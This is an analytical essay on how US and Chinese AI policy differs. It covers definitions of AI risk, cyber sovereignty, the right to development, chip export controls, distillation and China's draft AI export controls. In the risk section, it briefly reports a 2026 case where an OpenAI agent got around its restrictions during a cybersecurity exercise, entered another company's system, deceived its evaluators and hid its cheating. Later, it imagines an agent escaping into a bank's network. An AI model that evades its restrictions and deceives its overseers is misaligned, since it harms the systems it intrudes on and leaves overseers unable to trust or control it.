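If a gang used a Chinese open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers, both governments would call it misuse. An open-weight model's developer publishes its internal parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. TC260 listed automated cyberattacks as an AI risk in 2024, and in 2025 it warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 warning the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but they find the proposed remedy, more assessment of inherited security flaws, unsatisfying.

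The governments would probably disagree about who else was responsible. Bessent has called the Chinese models that attackers use "dangerous" in themselves, and CAISI's duties include finding weaknesses in them. Beijing puts more of the burden on users. Version 3.0 specifies what people who download open models must not do with them, according to Wen's interviewer. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers also promote such models partly because defenders can inspect and adapt them. But China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data centre said China's routine testing for open-source backdoors and for the strength of safety guardrails still had gaps.

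Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese logistics firm's system. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise and entered another company's system. It deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the case in September, according to Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026).

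If nobody told the agent to break in, the break-in was not misuse. Washington would most likely treat it as a failure of a frontier model, similar to the loss of control in Biden's order and the uncontrollable agents that Bessent has suggested discussing with China. Beijing could place it under the new guidance on agents. But Chinese officials would also see an intrusion from the United States, and would probably want to know whether the American government was behind it. In the first hours, the victim could not easily tell an accident from an attack.

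If a chatbot falsely told users that a provincial leader had fled the country, Beijing would count that as an AI risk, because TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, links false AI-generated information to national and ideological security. It would matter little whether the model had invented the story or a user had planted it.

If an American chatbot told Americans a similar story about a governor, the Trump administration would probably not count it as an AI risk. It regards most official efforts against misinformation as censorship, and American law protects much false political speech. It would view a Chinese chatbot differently. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it also measured how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. Washington treats political output as a risk when it suspects a foreign government of shaping it, while Beijing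 also worries about domestic rumours.

TC260's 2024 text warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools. It lists this among the inherent risks of AI, in the same subsection as software backdoors, although a decision made in Washington is not a property of the technology. The entry makes more sense as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security), which a country lacks if a foreign government can stop its AI industry from working.

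American officials regard chip controls as a protection against an AI risk, because the controls slow a rival's progress, and would not call the cut-off itself an AI risk. China does not object to export controls in general, since the same TC260 text tells companies that provide models and algorithms abroad to obey them. The officials and experts who presented version 3.0 still included the supply chain in its scope, presumably still with American restrictions in mind.

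| Case | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack with a Chinese open-weight model | Yes: misuse by non-state actors. Inferred: also a danger from the Chinese model itself | Yes: application risk, abuse for cyberattacks. Inferred: mainly the user's fault |
| An American company's agent breaks into a foreign system | Inferred: yes, as a failure of a frontier model | Inferred: yes, as an agent risk and possible loss of control, and perhaps as a hostile intrusion |
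| A chatbot spreads a political rumour | Inferred: no if the chatbot is American; yes, as foreign influence, if it is Chinese | Yes: application risk, a threat to ideological security. Inferred: also to public order |
| A cut-off of chips | Inferred: no, because the controls protect against AI risk | Yes: inherent risk, under supply chain security |

The two governments agree most about criminal attacks and least about chips. Even where they agree on the category of risk, they may disagree on how serious an event is. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues in *超越二元论* (2025) that actors who perceive different levels of risk will also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which makes friction between them more likely.

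### Is the contrast out of date?

In September 2026, Xi called for joint action against AI misuse, an issue generally seen as Washington's. The usual contrast between the two governments' agendas may no longer hold.

By 2024, American and Chinese definitions of AI risk already overlapped on misuse. Biden's October 2023 executive order had warned of models that would help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction. Eleven months later, the first framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, warned that AI would help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" them. Both texts then describe the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws against a "wide range" of targets. The framework almost certainly drew on the American definition, although the two governments had publicly accused each other of misuse and repression in Geneva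 four months before its release. Chinese technical experts had evidently accepted much of the American list of risks well before Chinese diplomats began to use its vocabulary.

The two governments differ more clearly on risks other than misuse. China's list includes ideology and the supply of chips, which have no real equivalent on the American list. The gap has widened on discrimination and the effects of AI on workers, which concerned both governments under Biden but receive much less attention from the Trump administration.

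What a government enforces is better evidence of what it counts as an AI risk than the terms it uses. The American government has enforced chip controls, and in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models. China's binding AI rules have been mainly about content, and Xi's remark on misuse did not change any of them. A Chinese company still has more to fear from its regulator over a political rumour than over a weakness that might help a criminal.

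## Sovereignty: from the internet to AI

Chinese officials justify their control over what chatbots tell people with cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may govern the internet, data and online content on its territory without outside interference. China developed the doctrine for websites and social media and has applied it to AI since 2023. In the talks, it separates the AI matters that Beijing will negotiate with a foreign government from those it considers purely domestic.

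### The founding texts

The *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), issued by the information office of China's cabinet, states that the internet within Chinese territory is "under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that foreigners who use it there must obey Chinese law. The same chapter lists what nobody may publish, including pornography, incitement to ethnic hatred, and anything that subverts state power, damages the state's "honor and interests", jeopardises its religious policy or spreads rumours. The doctrine therefore covered ideas as well as cables and servers from the start. The white paper also argues that information must flow safely before it can flow freely.

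In 2014, China held the first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. On the last day, the organisers tried to rush through a "consensus" on respecting every country's internet sovereignty, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The attempt failed, but it gave the idea its first big international audience, as Graham Webster (2017) notes in *Observations on China's New International Cyberspace Cooperation Strategy*.

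Xi Jinping came to Wuzhen himself a year later. In a speech that the foreign ministry published as *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), he proposed four principles for reforming internet governance, putting cyber sovereignty ahead of peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He derived cyber sovereignty from the United Nations Charter, which gives all states equal legal standing. He argued that each country may choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and may take part in international governance as an equal. He also said that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs, or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security.

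Those prohibitions were clearly aimed at the United States. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, and Chinese officials had become anxious about relying on foreign technology.

The fullest official definition is in China's *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017), which Xinhua published in English. Under the strategy, governments have jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure, resources and activities on their territory, and the right to protect them from attack. They may also make laws "with no foreign interference". In return, no country should use digital technology to interfere in another's affairs or exploit a technical advantage to endanger another's supply chain. Xi's 2015 list of principles did not mention supply chains. By 2024, TC260's list of AI risks included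 a similar concern in its entry on export restrictions.

### From websites to chatbots

Generative AI created a problem for rules written for websites. When someone posts a banned slogan, the police can look for the author, but it is less clear who the author is if a chatbot composed it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven Chinese agencies, make the company providing the service responsible as the producer of the content.

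The measures took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A service must uphold "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official moral code, and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Much of this repeats the 2010 list, but the remedy is new. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. The state's authority thus extends beyond published content to the training of models.

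Under a separate article, if a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice usually means blocking it. Whether the rules apply depends on where the user is, regardless of where the company or its servers are.

Two months later China turned this domestic practice into a proposal for all countries. Its foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks those who provide AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". An American company that offers a chatbot in Shanghai would have to follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese company with customers in Ohio would have to follow American law. In a second clause on sovereignty, the initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in other countries'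 "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

The clause on manipulation is much harder to apply because it depends on the intent behind the use of AI. If a DeepSeek model gives an American user Beijing's view of Taiwan, the company can plausibly say that it trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, not to influence American opinion. An American developer whose chatbot describes the 1989 Tiananmen massacre to a student in Beijing could similarly say that it was not trying to influence Chinese opinion. Neither case clearly breaks the clause, although China could still block the American chatbot under its domestic rules.

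The AI passage the two governments agreed on in September 2026 does not mention sovereignty. But after the summit, Wang Yi explained to reporters what Beijing means by the agreed phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". According to Guangming Online, he said respect includes respect for each other's sovereignty. He defined reciprocity as equality in sovereignty, with neither country above the other. Americans more often use "reciprocity" when discussing tariffs. Wang's definitions do not bind the United States, but Chinese negotiators can use them to present a dispute over AI content as a breach of agreed terms.

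### Legal sovereignty, cyber sovereignty and sovereign AI

In February 2026 the United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi. According to The National (2026), the text promotes international cooperation while "respecting national sovereignty". This many countries could agree partly because governments use "sovereignty" to mean several different things.

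| Term | What a state claims | What would violate or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sovereignty | Authority to make and enforce law on its territory, as the equal of other states | Foreign police search a data centre without permission |
| Cyber sovereignty | Control over the online information that reaches its population, without outside interference | A foreign government uses AI-written posts to turn citizens against local officials |
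| Sovereign AI | Chips, data centres and models that it owns or can rely on | A foreign supplier stops delivering chips or withdraws a model |

Almost every government accepts legal sovereignty, including the United States, which applies its own law to Chinese apps on American phones. Cyber sovereignty is more contentious because it treats political information from abroad as a possible attack. Sovereign AI mainly concerns who owns and supplies the technology. A country could censor its internet strictly while running everything on American chips. The United States has the chips and the models but rejects government control of political speech. China wants to control both political information and the supply of AI technology. Its 2023 measures forbid subversive output and also encourage domestic algorithms, chips and software.

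American officials have adopted the language of sovereign AI to sell American products. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology", called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic, and offered American systems with the promise that "it's yours". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, however, describes the export programme as a way to keep the United States dominant through worldwide adoption of American technology and standards.

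A buyer might own the building and the data and still depend on Washington for new chips and access to the best models. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed that dependence. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on, uses several suppliers, and makes sure it can move its systems between them. That seems more realistic for most countries than owning everything or trusting one supplier.

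### Is the American refusal of global rules also a sovereignty argument?

The United States and China partly agree on sovereignty, since both hold that outsiders should not impose rules on a country that has not chosen them. American officials have defended this principle in terms a Chinese diplomat could have used. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), American diplomats told a United Nations committee that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty", and Kratsios warned in New Delhi against sacrificing "national self-determination".

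However, the two governments want to protect different things. Beijing mainly defends the state's power to control content and society against foreign governments, companies and ideas, while Washington defends Americans' freedom to build and sell AI without an international regulator. China argues that strict rules at home are an exercise of sovereignty. The Trump administration usually wants fewer rules at home too, so it objects to regulation in general as much as to foreign regulation. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

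Washington has recruited other countries to its preference against strict AI laws, which suggests that sovereignty is not its main concern. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries have committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, under an American initiative on supply chains. Those countries signed voluntarily, so the declaration does not violate their sovereignty, but it shows that the United States cares about what other countries choose as well as about their right to choose.

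China's position also contains an apparent contradiction, since it defends sovereignty while its 2023 Initiative supports an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. Chinese officials see no contradiction because they believe sovereignty includes an equal say in making international rules, and that a state keeps its independence when it consents to a rule. The United States objects to central control by an international body, and a state's initial consent does little to address that objection. The two governments therefore disagree about global rules even though both are committed to sovereignty.

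### The Chinese argument, premise by premise

Chinese leaders have never set out the case for applying cyber sovereignty to AI as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed from their texts:

1. States are equal in sovereignty under the United Nations Charter, and this principle covers all relations between them.
2. The internet is no exception. As Xi put it in Wuzhen, cyberspace is virtual but the "players in cyberspace are real", and they live under some government's laws.
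3. AI services operate through the same networks and put information in front of the same people, so the same authority covers them.
4. Countries differ in their conditions and traditions, so they can reasonably disagree about which information is dangerous.
5. Each state may therefore set the rules for AI on its territory. Foreign suppliers must obey those rules, and no state may use AI to disrupt another's political or social order.

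Few governments would dispute the claims about the Charter, the internet and AI services. Countries do differ, but the argument from their differences is weaker than it looks because it lets a government speak for its whole society. A government that bans criticism cannot easily show that its people agree with the ban. Emmie Hine of Yale, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, thinks China's frequent appeals to ethical pluralism are probably a mix of genuine belief and diplomatic strategy.

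The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. A government's authority over its own territory justifies blocking a foreign chatbot there, but it doesn't obviously give that government any claim over what people say in another country, even when people in its territory hear or read it.

#### The objection that it shields censorship

Rights groups made this criticism as soon as Xi had spoken in 2015. DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported their view that China was only trying to justify enforcing its authority online. Capital FM (2015) noted that China was blocking Facebook, Twitter and Google at the time, while conference participants got unrestricted access. Five years earlier, *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), from a US congressional commission on China, had highlighted the white paper's claims that Beijing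 guaranteed free speech online and that its controls were "consistent with international practices".

The Chinese reply, as given in China Daily (2015), is that the internet is not beyond the law and that each country should govern it under its own laws. Xi added that freedom is the purpose of order and order the guarantee of freedom. This is a good answer to people who think governments should leave the internet alone, but most critics object only to particular laws, such as those against harming the state's honour, under which the government is both the offended party and the judge. The doctrine's only defence of those laws is that foreigners have no right to interfere. The critics are right that it shields censorship, although it would equally shield a democracy's rules on hate speech or children's safety.

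#### The objection that AI harms cross borders

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in Texas, and the gang that attacks it with a Chinese open-weight model is in a third country. China has authority over the developer and the United States over the hospital, but neither can deal with the whole chain of events alone. If every state deals only with its own territory, a careless state can endanger all the others.

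Chinese officials have long replied to this by arguing that countries need to cooperate. The 2010 white paper describes the world's internets as connected but under "different sovereignties", and gives this as the reason for cooperation. Xi called cyber security a challenge from which no country could "stay aloof or immune". In October 2026 Wang Yi told two American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

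The reply works in principle, because sovereign states often make treaties, but it is less helpful when a state declines to join, or joins and does little. Xi's 2015 principle that no country should "connive at" cyber activities that undermine another's security comes closest to a duty to prevent harm abroad, but he proposed no way to check whether a government was tolerating such activities. The Initiative's clause on suppliers covers providing products and services to other countries, and it is unclear whether a developer who posts a model online for anyone to download is providing it to any particular country.

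### What the doctrine implies for three items in talks

None of these proposals is on the published agenda in this exact form, so the likely Chinese positions are inferences from the texts.

#### Foreign testing of a model

Suppose Washington proposed that American experts test an unreleased Chinese model inside the developer's laboratory. The laboratory is under Chinese jurisdiction, so Beijing could allow the visit but would see no obligation to. The 2023 measures let Chinese inspectors, but not foreign ones, demand explanations of a public service's training data and algorithms. The Chinese inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. American officials would hardly want Chinese testers in Anthropic's offices either, though they would probably cite technology theft before sovereignty.

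The doctrine gives Beijing no good reason to object when Americans download a published Chinese model and test it on their own computers, because the testing happens on American territory. By the same logic, Washington could not object if China required a security assessment of an American chatbot before letting the Chinese public use it.

An exchange of testing methods would be easier still. Each government could learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities and then examine its own companies, though neither would see the other's results. Bessent has said he expects such an exchange, and the 2023 Initiative calls for testing systems based on levels of risk.

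The dialogue would also require the right people. A Brookings article on how the two countries can reduce urgent AI risks describes the 2024 Geneva meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The article lists open-source models and China's access to American ones among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

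#### Sharing incident data

Alerts between the two governments fit cyber sovereignty well because each state decides what to disclose about events on its territory. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped its restrictions and entered an American bank's network, Beijing could warn Washington through the incident channel without giving up any authority.

Besides a warning, the bank's engineers would soon need the agent's records, the instructions it had received, and perhaps a conversation with the developers. The 2023 measures require companies to keep users' inputs and records confidential, and a direct American request to the company would bypass the Chinese state. Beijing would probably insist on passing everything through officials, which could take hours during an attack. It might also hesitate to send a full account if Washington could use it as evidence that China had tolerated the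 intrusion.

The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). "Incident" is still undefined, so Beijing could argue on grounds of sovereignty that the term covers a sudden flood of AI-made rumours from American accounts. American officials would be reluctant to treat political speech as an emergency, so it would be easier for the two sides to agree on a definition limited to events such as intrusions and loss of control.

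#### Rules on AI-made political content

Covert political influence using AI seems, in theory, a promising subject for talks. China and its partners resolved to "jointly combat" AI-driven manipulation of public opinion in the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), and American officials have complained for years about foreign influence campaigns. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American models as free of "embedded political orthodoxies", presumably with Chinese models in mind. The two governments could promise not to secretly use AI to influence each other's domestic politics. Each would suspect the other of cheating, but the promise would be consistent with both countries' principles.

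A broader rule would quickly cause disputes. If a private group in California used AI to make entirely accurate Chinese-language videos about factory strikes in Guangdong, Beijing could call them an attempt to disturb China's social order and ask Washington to stop them. American law gives officials no general power to do so, and the Trump administration would see the request as an attempt to extend Chinese censorship to California. China could still block the videos at home without an agreement with the United States, as it already does with much foreign content.

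## The right to development and the complaint of technology denial

Beijing complains that other governments withhold technology from China, especially American chips. It bases this complaint on the right to development, the claim that every country is entitled to build and use AI for its own growth, whatever its size or political system. This is separate from cyber sovereignty, which concerns what a state may keep out of its territory.

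### From a 1986 declaration to AI

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and eight countries abstaining. The declaration calls development an "inalienable human right", which entitles every person and all peoples to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and to enjoy the results. It gives states a duty to cooperate to remove obstacles to development. It is not a treaty, so no country can use it to enforce a claim to another's goods.

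The 1986 declaration gives the right to development to persons and peoples, but Chinese texts on AI give it to countries. Under China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". By including social systems, the initiative rejects the argument that only democracies can be trusted with powerful AI. A right held by countries is more useful in disputes between governments, but it leaves out the political participation that the declaration also promised to individuals.

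The Initiative also calls for help for developing countries that lag behind in AI. Diplomats call this capacity building, which can mean training engineers, sharing models or advising regulators. China sponsored a UN resolution on it in 2024. The Initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers arising from "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

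These demands serve different countries. A health ministry in Laos that wants to use AI in its hospitals mostly lacks money and trained staff, and it would gain little if Washington let China buy better chips. China has both but cannot freely buy those chips. By putting both demands in one text, Beijing can present its own grievance as one the whole developing world shares.

### What counts as technology denial

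Technology denial means withholding chips, tools, models or investment from a country. Chinese officials apply the idea to American export controls, though they more often speak of "suppression" or the abuse of controls. The term is loaded because "denial" suggests that the country had a claim to the technology. American officials prefer to say that they are protecting the technology.

Refusing a licence for an Nvidia chip is a clear case of technology denial, while charging a high price is not, because it keeps out poor buyers of any nationality. Anthropic's decision to give only a few users access to Mythos is harder to classify. A company made that decision, and most of the world had no access either, but the effect on a Chinese bank trying to find its own security flaws was much the same as if a government had denied it access.

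### Beijing's argument

Chinese officials usually state the conclusion and leave out the steps. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. Advanced AI needs chips and tools that a few countries control, so a government that withholds them in order to slow another country down violates that right.
3. Cooperation on safety depends on trust, because each side has to reveal weaknesses and accept limits.
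4. A government that is trying to hold a country back gives it good reason to distrust requests for such cooperation.
5. The United States therefore cannot expect China's help on AI safety while it keeps the controls in place.

The Cold War shows that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger even while one denies technology to the other. The United States and its allies jointly embargoed advanced technology for the Soviet bloc for about forty years. During that time, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles. They did so because each feared war more than it resented the other. If an uncontrolled AI agent could damage both Chinese and American ports, China has its own reasons to help prevent that, however unfair it finds the chip controls.

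A Chinese official could answer that the Soviet Union already had its missiles when it agreed to limit them. China is still catching up in AI, so a joint limit on development might keep it in second place permanently, and inspections would give information about its laboratories to the government that is trying to slow them down. This is a good argument against inspections and development limits, but a much weaker one against a warning line, which has almost no downside for China.

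The two presidents agreed on an incident channel within a week of the New York talks on 20 September 2026, with the chip controls still in place. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Greer, those talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and calls this the subject that Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The exclusion is an American official's account, and the Chinese readout of the talks did not mention the proposed alert system.

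### Washington's argument

The American case appears most fully in a rule of November 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. With the steps filled in, it is roughly this:

1. Advanced models could help armed forces and intelligence services to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation.
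2. Training and running such models takes a great deal of computing power, and the best chips rely on American technology.
3. The Chinese state could use the models that Chinese companies build.
4. Keeping those chips from Chinese companies therefore makes the world safer, and controls on a few items leave ordinary trade alone.
5. No government should give up one safety measure to get talks about others.

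The first two steps come directly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The refusal to bargain dates back to at least August 2023, when Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said she had turned down a Chinese request to ease the controls because the United States does not negotiate on national security.

Bessent said in May 2026 that the American lead made the talks possible. If he was right, chip controls help the talks by preserving that lead, which is almost the opposite of Beijing's argument. But the lead was not large. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

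Washington has negotiated over the controls, so it is hard to call them non-negotiable. As part of the trade bargain that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended one rule for a year from 10 November 2025. That rule had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Trump had already announced that the government would take a quarter of the revenue from sales of the H200 to China, which makes it difficult to argue that the chip is too dangerous to sell.

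American officials can reply that controls have to change as technology ages, that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that case-by-case review still lets them refuse exports. That explains the January revision fairly well, but not the suspension of the affiliates rule, which had nothing to do with the age of any chip. Washington exchanged that suspension for Chinese concessions on trade. Although the controls are excluded from the AI dialogue, Washington has negotiated over some of them in the trade talks.

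The controls also may not work as a safety measure. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the results mixed, arguing that the controls have raised Chinese companies' costs and limited their access to the best hardware, but have also pushed China to develop substitutes. DeepSeek reportedly designed V4 to work closely with chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. A control that delays a rival for a few years may still be worth having, but during that time it also strengthens the Chinese suppliers that will eventually make it useless.

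### Distillation

Since 2025 Washington has had its own complaint about technology, which is that Chinese companies take it from American ones through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's parameters and needs far less computing power than it would to reach the same ability alone.

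Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Asia Times, Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that it did not condone intellectual property theft.

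In Washington's view, distillation also undermines the chip controls. A company that cannot buy enough chips to work out how to solve hard problems can instead pay for another model's answers and train on them. The November rule lists "algorithmic theft" as a threat, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

Five days after Bessent's remarks, a commentary in China's state-run Global Times attributed America's "panic" to the quality of Chinese models, which it said were now competing directly with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. That may well be true, but it does not rebut the accusation of distillation, since a distilled model can also be very good.

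China could better defend distillation by arguing that American companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. On this view, a customer who uses those answers to train another model has at most broken the terms of service. China's draft export controls are consistent with this view because they do not treat access to a model through a website or programming interface as an export of the model's technology. Distillation normally uses such access. The defence would be weaker for a company that opened thousands of accounts under false names, as Anthropic described.

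The right to development also does not settle whether distillation is acceptable. If a country has a right to AI, its companies might see distillation as a way to get what others unfairly withhold. But the 2023 Initiative asks countries to share knowledge, which is hard to read as permission to take it without consent.

### The chip curbs before Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that addressed a gap in the older controls. A Chinese AI company could rent thousands of Nvidia chips in a non-Chinese data centre in Malaysia, and its engineers could train a model on them from Shanghai without the chips ever entering China. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to such a company. Data centres already serving Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence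 to continue.

The rule applies based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it through a subsidiary in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the rule covers companies from every country under an American arms embargo, more than twenty in all, including Iran and North Korea. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat.

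The bureau says the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of these companies to train advanced models on American chips. The same model may help design missiles and help a hospital read scans, and the rule restricts the computing power for both. American officials would say that nobody can separate the two uses in advance. They are probably right, but this means that controls on military AI also restrict economic development, as Beijing has complained.

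The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A Brazilian company now needs Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can buy without it, so Beijing's complaint about unequal access has some basis outside China.

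The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives a domestic reason for the rule, which is that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The article adds that Trump often threatens or takes punitive action on technology before such meetings. If he wanted leverage, the rule was a bargaining tool as well as a safety measure.

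The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's department was therefore helping to write new chip curbs in the same weeks that he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China. He may have seen no tension between the two, but to a Chinese negotiator it would look like the situation that Beijing's argument describes.

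In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. He said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Neither spokesman threatened the AI dialogue. Two days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety, which suggests that Beijing did not treat an end to technology denial as a condition for talking.

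### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data as banned and the design of certain advanced AI chips as restricted. The ban would also cover AI that generates and alters malicious software, while AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence.

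Chinese companies could still offer most of their AI abroad. The draft would apply when a company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would receive licences almost automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight.

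| | American rule, November 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad | 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and chip designs |
| Whom it affects | Companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and buyers in five more countries | Foreign recipients in general |
| Main exemptions | Recommendation systems; American-owned companies in the five countries | Apps and online access; technology already public |
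| Stated danger | Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, theft of algorithms | Attacks on critical systems, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors |
| Status | In force since 19 November | Comment period closed on 15 November; exporters must register in the meantime |

The commerce ministry's explanation sounded much like Washington's arguments. In the ministry's published answers, a spokesman said that all major economies control sensitive technology and that China was following international practice to prevent loss of control and improper spread. He warned of what could happen if "non-state actors", whom Bessent had also named in May, got hold of such tools, and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

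Beijing can therefore no longer argue that withholding AI technology is wrong in itself. It has accepted the central American premise that an export control can be a safety measure, and that the exporting government decides what is too dangerous to share. Its best remaining argument is a narrower one, based on a real difference in whom the controls target. The ministry says its list is not aimed at any particular country, whereas the American rule is expressly meant to hinder companies from China and a group of other states.

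But the Chinese controls also serve purposes other than safety. The 40 technologies include methods for making solar cells, a field in which Chinese companies lead the world. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the list would help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. An American official could make the same argument about Nvidia's chips. In April, China's planning agency had also blocked Meta from buying Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. According to Zhang, officials concluded that some of Manus's technology needed approval before leaving China.

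The draft also would not treat all foreigners equally. The ministry promised easier exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Helping poorer countries is consistent with the right to development, but easier access for one organisation's members comes close to the "exclusive groups" that the 2023 Initiative opposes.

The restrictions could go further. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Trivium China observed at the time that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of its models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States. Washington had once planned to control model exports too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*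 (2025), issued in Biden's last week in office, covered the parameters of some closed models, but nobody enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it. By then, China was proposing more systematic export controls than the United States on models, though not on chips.

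## Whether the United Nations should lead

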